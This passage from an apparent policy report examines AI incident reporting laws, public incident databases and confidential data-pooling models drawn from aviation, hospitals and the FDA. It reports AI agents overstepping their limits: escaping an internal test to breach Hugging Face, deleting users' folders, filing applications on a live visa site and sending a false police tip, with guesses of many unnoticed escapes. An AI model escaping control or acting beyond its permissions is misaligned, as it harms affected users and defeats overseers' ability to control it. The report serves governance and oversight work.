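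The White House has asked for more through its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hoefer, the task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents that involve their models, then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The task force is interested in hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules), and control incidents. Its demand sounds mandatory, but Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when agents escape.

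### How the 2026 incidents fared

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried out the breach after escaping from an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

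GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This fits the wording of SB 53, which defines a reportable incident in four ways. Two of the definitions require death or bodily injury, and nobody suffered either. The third concerns catastrophic risk, which can include an autonomous cyberattack, but only if the potential harm reaches 50 victims or $1 billion. Under the fourth, which concerns deception, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself to get around its controls, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

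OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, hold that the breach was reportable, although future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta call the duty unclear, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice sets a separate deadline for reporting them. But neither the Commission's statement nor the Code can add a category to the Act, so a court could follow the Act's narrower wording.

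The test itself may also fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. One of the two models was unreleased, but customers were already using the other that month.

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Uuk describes a milder step, writing that by late November the Commission had sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents of its own. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission would not need to ask how many incidents had occurred if it already received every relevant report.

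The table below compares this breach with three other failures. Only the Hugging Face row is based on official statements. The other rows are based on the wording of the rules, applied to the facts.

| Event | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Disputed; OpenAI reported it | No, according to state officials | Yes |
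| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete applications on a live US visa site during a test | No listed harm | No injury | Very probably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes users' personal folders | Only if the loss counts as serious harm to property | No injury | Unclear, because the users had set no sandbox |
| An AI scribe repeatedly writes down wrong doses | Only if a patient suffers serious harm and someone traces it to the note | No | No |

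The mandatory rules work least well for the failures in the last two rows, which are also the most likely to recur across many deployers without anyone noticing.

Deadlines would also have achieved less than they seem to, because they start only when a company becomes aware of the incident. A company that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time to report. Hoefer reports that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but Anthropic might well have met California's 15-day limit if the event had counted as a critical safety incident.

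Companies may not find most incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the developers' own researchers say hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Those figures are guesses, but they suggest that a stricter reporting duty would achieve little without better detection.

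### Traces of these duties in recorded incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often incident records show signs that such duties were met. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480, after limiting the period to 2020–2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other unsuitable cases. They then used software to search each record's text and data for evidence of compliance with nine provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary NIST framework.

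In 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. It found no sign of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents serious enough for Article 73. Companies withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of all cases, though usually after the harm had become public. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 456 of the 480 incidents, and internal monitoring detected the other 24.

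These rates do not measure lawbreaking, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone when the incidents happened, and many of the incidents took place outside the EU. Reports to regulators may also be confidential, and a database of news stories would not show those. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured public evidence and made no legal findings, and that the database probably misses problems that companies found and fixed themselves.

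Their most striking comparison is also partly circular. Of the cases that internal monitoring detected, 87.5% complied at least partly with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. But the software judged compliance with Article 72 on two things, one of which was how the incident came to light. Cases found by internal monitoring were therefore likely to score well from the start, so the gap is little evidence of whether monitoring improves compliance in other ways. The more useful finding is that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents, which suggests that a central body that listened only to developers would miss many of the failures that become public.

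### How wide the trigger should be

The GovAI brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI policy institute in September 2026, responds to the summer's breaches with seven recommendations for lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
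4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot legal safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have covered the Hugging Face breach without any argument over its severity. Attribution and preserved data would help investigators replay a failure and tie it to a model version. The package would mainly help people learn more from each serious event. It would improve the numerator of a failure rate, but none of the seven concerns the denominator.

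A reasonable case can be made for keeping mandatory triggers narrow. One reason is the burden of reporting, which US utilities already face in cybersecurity. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a single cyber incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A frontier developer with customers in Europe and the three states could soon face the same problem, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days.

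A duty to report near misses could also produce too many reports to review promptly. In the earlier example of 200 deployers, the agent deleted about 40 folders a month. If it nearly deleted ten times as many, the duty would add 400 reports a month for this one type of failure. If each took ten hours to investigate and write up, the deployers would need the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. The central body would also have to read every report, and one about a real emergency might have to wait in the same queue. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden inside companies, where staff must sort through many automated alerts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, stresses that actionable information must reach the right people in time.

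Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires of them. A large developer that fails to report under SB 53 risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can usually establish whether someone has died, but whether an agent's odd behaviour created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk is a matter of judgement. A lawyer would probably advise reporting either everything or as little as possible.

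These arguments are convincing for detailed reports with short deadlines, which are meant to let somebody act quickly. They are much weaker against a monthly count of failures by type and model version, which needs no legal judgement about each case and little work once a deployer has set up its logging. Mandatory thresholds can coexist with voluntary channels, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers them as parts of one system. The US has drifted towards this combination, with narrow state laws that require reports and a broad federal invitation to report voluntarily. But when reporting is voluntary, nobody knows what share of failures is reported.

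### The missing denominator

If a faulty model version raised the 40 deletions a month to 80, California's law would require no reports, because the deletions injured nobody. The EU might receive one or two reports, if a lost database counted as serious harm to property. Even if every deployer voluntarily reported every deletion, the central body would still not know how many tasks the model had attempted.

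None of these laws would supply that figure, because they do not require developers to report regularly how many tasks each model version has run, or deployers to report how many went well. Article 72 will make providers of high-risk systems collect some performance data from late 2027, but each provider will keep its own data, and the article does not cover a coding agent that deletes files on a programmer's laptop. A regulator can ask a company for usage figures during an inquiry, but by then it already suspects a problem.

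Deployers often have the most information about failures but the fewest duties to report them. Outside the EU's high-risk rules, none of these laws requires a hospital, bank or software firm to report the failures it has seen. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

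## What existing AI incident databases can and cannot show

Because the law requires so few reports, most public knowledge of AI failures comes from people and software that have collected thousands of cases from news stories. Two US schemes, one for medical devices and one for automated vehicles, also collect reports of AI failures, and companies must report to them. All of these sources can show that something went wrong, but very few can show how often such failures happen.

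### How four databases collect cases

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes and had no shared record of them (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Anyone can submit a case, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. In mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit whatever they happen to read, so the contents depend heavily on what a small group reads.

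The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead. It takes clusters of articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. In mid-2026 it had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but the larger total doesn't mean it covers more events. The software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news when a victim sues can become a second incident. The monitor also includes general articles about a danger that describe no particular event.

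The AIAAIC repository, an independent project that Charlie Pownall started in 2019, has more than 1,000 entries and a wider scope. It also lists controversies, such as a public dispute over a school's use of facial recognition, so an entry may not involve a failure.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and by cause, for instance whether a person or the AI caused the harm and whether it was intentional. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classifications. Because the tracker does not look for new cases, a pattern that appears in both the tracker and the database counts as one piece of evidence.

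### How harms drop out before they reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm must pass to enter a public database. Suppose an AI scribe at a small hospital writes the wrong dose into a patient's notes, and the patient falls ill.

| Filter | What has to happen | Harms that tend to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that the dose was wrong | Slow or widely spread harms, such as a job applicant's rejection by every employer |
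| Attribution | Someone realises that the scribe made the mistake, not the doctor who signed the note | Errors that look human, and decisions where nobody disclosed the use of AI |
| Recording | The hospital writes the case down and keeps the record | Harms in places with weak record-keeping |
| Disclosure | Someone who knows of the case makes it public | Cases that companies or governments keep confidential |
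| Capture | A contributor or the OECD's software finds the story | Stories in local media or less widely spoken languages |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | Near misses, where the definition requires actual harm |

A harm must pass all six filters to enter the database, so the losses multiply. If each filter passes half of the harms that reach it, only 0.5^6, or 1.6%, enter the database. At a pass rate of 90% per filter, 53% do. Two equally common types of failure with these pass rates could therefore differ 34-fold in their number of entries.

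Mengesha and colleagues give examples of incidents that are likely and unlikely to be recorded. A shocking answer in English from a US chatbot will almost certainly get an entry if it goes viral. If a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, its owner may eventually replace it without anyone ever describing the pattern. A central body that set its priorities by the number of entries would investigate the chatbot and miss the credit model.

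Companies know of many cases that never become public. McGregor argues that they have legal reasons to keep quiet, because a frank account of a harm and its cause could become evidence against them in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. McGregor writes that many companies instead collect similar information as "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, without calling it harm.

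### Why a rising count proves little

The AI Incident Database grew from 1,200 incidents in October 2025 to 1,460 by mid-2026. Such a rise can have three causes, because

number of entries = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose use of a system triples, harm per use halves, and growing media interest doubles the share of harms that reach the database. The number of entries then triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though each use is half as risky.

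Readers can easily overinterpret a count. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 post on the database's blog stating that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud "on an industrial scale".

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct for growth in use. Its incident index combines AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about content and accounts they acted against. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, processed text and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose by roughly 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They also fell in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two data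 sources.

This fall in the ratio is weak evidence that AI became safer. The indices cover only three years, and the incident index counts misuse that companies blocked as well as actual harm. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy. If so, the ratio would have fallen even if harm per use had stayed the same. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, which has an interest in showing that the risk is manageable.

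### A check against mandatory collision reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news-based incident records can be compared with a nearly accurate record of what happened. California requires every company that tests these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Incidents were reported in the database an average of 170 days after they happened, so its count for any recent month is likely to be too low.

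The team assigned each month in each source to one of six phases, based on the level and trend of its counts. The phases run from no known incidents, through rapid growth and a persistently high level, to a low level that safety measures keep under control. To measure how well the two sources agreed, they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

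A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, which is close to chance. The monthly counts also showed no statistically significant correlation when one series was shifted by up to six months to allow for late news reports.

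Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the official data had no month in the "no known incidents" phase, so the two could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, when chance would have produced about eight. The sources also covered different things. The 75 incidents included cases from outside California and Teslas under human supervision, while the official reports included many minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. (The paper's stated dates for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

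The number of database incidents was roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. That decline could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but checking for it required mileage data.

Abraham and colleagues then read the articles to see what an expert could recover from them. They excluded Teslas, focused on California and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. They write that these events identified two of the most important shifts in the official data. The nearest shifts their statistical test found in that data were in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months before the Cruise dates.

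This result is promising, but it isn't a proper test of expert judgement, because the readers were the study's authors, who also analysed the official data. A fair test would use outside experts who had not seen that data. The turning points also concern how many cars were on the road, and we can learn little from them about whether each car had become safer.

The preprint and the conference version report the same kappa but differ in emphasis. The preprint's abstract omits the kappa and presents the case study as evidence that informed experts can judge which phase a risk is in. In the conference abstract, Abraham and colleagues report the near-chance agreement and conclude that statistics applied to incident databases alone are insufficient. They also write that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss", a stronger claim than the exercise can support.

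A second case study in the paper, on deepfakes, had no official data to check against. The team estimated exposure from the number of times programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, which held up when they varied the analysis settings. But bookmarks measure programmers' interest in the tools, not how many deepfakes people make. Under the full six-phase rules, the period after the rise counted as "endemic mitigated". The team overrode this and called it "endemic unmitigated", because nobody had shown that any outside measure had produced a lasting reduction in risk.

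### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging trends without waiting for complete reports. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count as harm, and over what period. The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, from the best evidence available:

1. a direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports;
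2. a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and user numbers;
3. a range that experts consider plausible;
4. no estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The analyst then compares the trends in exposure and harm per use. The risk is "escalating" if both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the risk is "unclassifiable".

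The main case study is about conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
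| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that the problem had become six times worse. The method classifies the problem as "mitigating" with a probability of 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". The total number of harmful conversations still rose by about 1.6 million.

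The entries were hard to count. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were general accounts. One of the general accounts reported OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The software's estimate of recorded harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, mainly because of that entry and one other. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three distinct cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general articles.

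There is much less evidence for the improvement per conversation than the table suggests. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all the main chatbots to estimate exposure. They then multiplied exposure by the share of bad answers that OpenAI's models gave in the company's own tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. Dividing the result by exposure gives back the test results, averaged over each year. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends on whether OpenAI's tests resemble real conversations and whether other companies' models improved as much. OpenAI deliberately used difficult conversations in its tests, so the true share of bad answers may have been much lower in both years.

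The option to abstain is the method's most useful feature. When Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could classify neither, partly because attackers do not report their failed attempts. A central body that published such results would make clear which data it lacked, which would not be visible in a chart of rising incident counts.

### What the FDA's reports show about AI devices

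The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. It had authorised about 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024, and its list had grown to 1,247 by December 2025, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026).

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the FDA's device database for reports on 823 AI/ML devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023, about one per device over 14 years. Most concerned two types of product, a system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275). The researchers write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. That is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories account for 82%, but the reports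 are highly concentrated by either figure.

As with drugs, a product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Some users of the glucose monitor had used expired test strips, and its maker may have reported more diligently than others. According to both reports classified as deaths, the device was not involved. Conversely, a remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

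The reports also lack basic information. All 943 omit where the event happened. 32% omit the date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and 30% omit the reporter's occupation, compared with 13%. Babic and colleagues consider such context especially important for AI, and the sepsis alarm's uneven results between hospitals support their view.

Some AI failures can't appear in an incident database because no single case reveals them. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device's estimates are far too high, but any one patient without the disease could be among the 20% expected not to have it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on how their devices perform and on changes in where and how people use them.

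For most AI medical devices, there are no reports to analyse. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for 903 devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 (91%), including 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled. Some reports may exist under names that the search missed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered devices cleared up to July 2023, likewise found reported adverse events for only 5.2%.

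### Mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes since 2021 under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The current version took effect in June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

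| Crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report unless the crash meets a criterion above |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Monthly | No report |
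| Near miss | No report | No report |

Companies must report what they learn from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, even if they haven't verified it. This threshold for reporting is far lower than the one in the AI laws, and it works well for finding individual problems. NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, states that reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. The agency is keeping the reporting order unchanged for now and plans to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected calls to include near misses because they would add to companies' work, and it estimates that companies already spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports.

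The order still doesn't produce crash rates, because companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. Companies can also ask the agency to keep the software version confidential, and outsiders then can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update.

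California's mileage reports fill part of this gap, and some operators, such as Waymo, publish their own mileage. With these figures, an analyst can estimate the incident rate for one company's fleet. Estimating it for one software version would also require that version's mileage.

### What each source is good for

| Source | Can it show that a failure type exists? | Can it show a trend? | Can it give a rate for one model? |
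|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, with articles to check | Only alongside separate data on use and reporting | No |
| OECD monitor | Yes, after a check for duplicates and general articles | Only alongside the same data | No |
| AIAAIC repository | Yes, if the entry describes an actual failure | Poorly, because it also counts controversies | No |
| MIT tracker | It helps to find similar cases but adds none | It has the same limits as the AI Incident Database | No |
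| FDA device reports | Yes, mainly for malfunctions | Poorly, because reporting is so uneven | No |
| US crash reports | Yes | Partly, if a company's reporting and mileage stay stable | Only with mileage for each software version |
| California collision and mileage reports | Yes | Yes, per mile | For a company's test fleet, but not for a software version |

News-based databases are most useful at the start of an investigation, when analysts can use one well-documented case to decide which failure to count. For example, an entry about GPT-5.6 deleting files would justify asking deployers to count deletions from then on. The number of confirmed cases is also a minimum for the true number of deletions.

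An empty search result deserves much less weight. A failure may be common and still have no entry if people rarely detect it or attribute it to AI. A central body would need deployers' own records to find such a failure, and many of those records are confidential.

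## How data can be pooled without exposing users or firms

Deployers often have good reasons to keep their records of AI failures private. A hospital's log of a wrong dose includes the patient's name. Logs from a bank can reveal the instructions it gives its model, and perhaps how to trick the model. A general promise of confidentiality would not persuade deployers to share, because each kind of information does a different kind of harm if it leaks.

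| What needs protecting | The danger | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conversations | Someone recognises a patient or customer | Leaving records with the deployer and releasing only totals | Removing names alone, because other details can identify a person |
| Trade secrets, such as prompts and usage figures | A competitor learns them | Combining many firms' figures before anyone sees them | Immunity from fines |
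| Unpatched weaknesses | An attacker exploits them | Telling only those who can fix them, and publishing later | Hiding who reported the weakness, because an attacker needs only the description |
| Candid accounts of a failure | A plaintiff or prosecutor uses them | Legal privilege or limited immunity | Encryption, because a court can order the firm to decrypt |

Legal liability is the most difficult problem. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show when the company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew at the time, which would help a plaintiff prove negligence. McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This may make one company's product safer, but a central body then receives no data to pool.

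Security researchers who find an unpatched weakness routinely tell the manufacturer privately and publish after the fix. McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents partly because such arrangements already exist. They may work less well for other AI failures. As *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out, a model's safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself, so there may be no clear point at which to end secrecy.

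### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

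The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the process:

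1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert without names to an organisation able to fix it.
3. Analysts group reports on the same event and may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also deletes other details that could identify anyone.
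5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, but it may learn of a violation from another source. In that case, the returned strip helps the pilot to claim limited immunity. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
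- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Accidents and crimes fall outside the promise altogether. NASA forwards such reports to the authorities with the names attached.

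By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to quick repairs. Los Angeles airport, for example, agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one. The FAA also fixed a mismatch between two charts over the direction of a holding pattern. As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, and it does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

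NASA also runs a railway version of the aviation reporting system, but only 23 of 800 US railway companies joined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* argues that AI developers are unlikely to be keener, because they compete closely and already resist sharing technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has hardly any unions.

NASA's method of protecting people would also hamper an AI investigation. The prompts, files and settings needed to replay a failure may identify the deployer even without its name. A central body could keep an anonymous summary and leave the technical record with the deployer under a case number, but a court could still order the deployer to produce that record. The FAA's immunity would not solve this problem either, because it covers only the regulator's own penalties and would not stop a customer from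 suing.

### Legal privilege for hospitals

A 2005 US law lets hospitals share analyses of their errors while largely keeping those analyses out of lawsuits. A hospital can contract with a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses errors and is neither a regulator nor a health insurer. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general, explains that an analysis becomes privileged if the hospital writes it in order to report it to the organisation and then reports it. With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain a privileged analysis for a lawsuit. Medical records, bills and other original documents are not privileged, so an injured patient can still use them in court.

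The organisation may also send reports to a national database. A contractor removes identifying details first, and no federal health agency can see the identifiable version.

Hospitals seem to value the arrangement locally. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations*, an earlier survey, found that over half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. National pooling has gone much less well. The national database received 200,110 reports in 2022, and only three of the 44 surveyed organisations that work with hospitals had contributed. One organisation told the inspectors that it alone collects 500,000 reports a year.

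Among hospitalised patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, 27% suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harm in the later period, so hospitals could not have shared those cases. The missed cases make the small change in harm a poor test of privilege, but they do suggest that legal protection achieves little if nobody notices the failure.

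Part of the problem is technical, because only about half of the organisations use the government's standard reporting format, and some of those have modified it. Hospitals also fear that the health department will punish them for what they report, or that a court will reject the privilege.

Court decisions give healthcare providers some reason to doubt that their reports to patient safety organisations will stay confidential. In July 2025 a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld the privilege for documents that a hospital had produced for its patient safety organisation and reported to it, according to the National Law Review. In 2026 a New York appeals court ordered a provider to hand over its reports because it had not shown that such an organisation had received and reviewed them. Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026) points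 out that the part of the law the provider relied on contains no such requirement.

A similar law for AI would have to state exactly which documents it covers. It could also give each deployer a dated receipt modeled on NASA's strip. Such a receipt would have helped in the New York case. The original logs should stay outside the privilege, as medical records do. Otherwise a company could report a failure and thereby keep the logs from the people the failure harmed.

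### Sending the question to the data

Legal protection makes it safer to hand over records. The FDA's Sentinel system avoids the handover by leaving the records where they are.

More than 80 million people took the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, which was on the market from May 1999 to September 2004. A clinical trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes for every 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies these figures to estimate that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. Because heart attacks and strokes are common, spontaneous reports don't easily reveal extra cases. According to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*, the public outcry led to a 2007 law that required the FDA to develop a system for finding risks in healthcare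 data. The FDA launched the system, called Sentinel, in 2008.

Its data partners are health organisations that hold insurance claims and medical records. According to the FDA, a study works as follows:

1. Each partner keeps control of its own records and converts them into a common format, so that the same field means the same thing everywhere.
2. A coordinating centre writes a single program to answer the FDA's question and sends it to the partners.
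3. Each partner runs the program on its own computers.
4. The partner sends back results that identify no patient.

According to the Sentinel Initiative, by October 2025 the database covered 138.7 million people whose records were still growing, and 1.5 billion person-years in total (a person-year is one person covered for one year). Because it includes people who took a drug without any problem, researchers can use it to calculate how often problems occur among people who took the drug.

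The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) lists the questions that the FDA has used Sentinel to study. One was whether ustekinumab, a drug for Crohn's disease, caused serious infections. The study finished in 2023, and the FDA decided that no further action was needed. Another question arose from a published report of one baby on a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, whose blood sugar fell dangerously low. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. The results and other evidence led to a new warning for all beta-blockers.

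Sentinel has been less productive at finding unsuspected problems. By the time of the assessment, its routine searches had produced two alerts that the FDA investigated as possible new signals, and the FDA closed both investigations at an early stage. Insurance claims also lack clinical detail, which rules out some studies.

A large database can also give a misleading answer. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received a surge of bleeding reports, according to NEJM Clinician. Sentinel's pilot version found only 1.6 cases of gut bleeding per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for the older drug warfarin, and the FDA blamed the surge on publicity. But NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administrations* describes a pooled analysis of clinical trials in which the risk was 41% higher with dabigatran. A later FDA study of Medicare patients also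 found more gut bleeding with dabigatran. Pink Sheet's *Pradaxa Increases GI Bleeding But Not Heart Attack Risk, Medicare Data Show* (2014) reports the FDA's explanation that the two populations may have differed in age. Comparisons of AI models have the same problem when the mix of tasks differs.

### What an AI version would need

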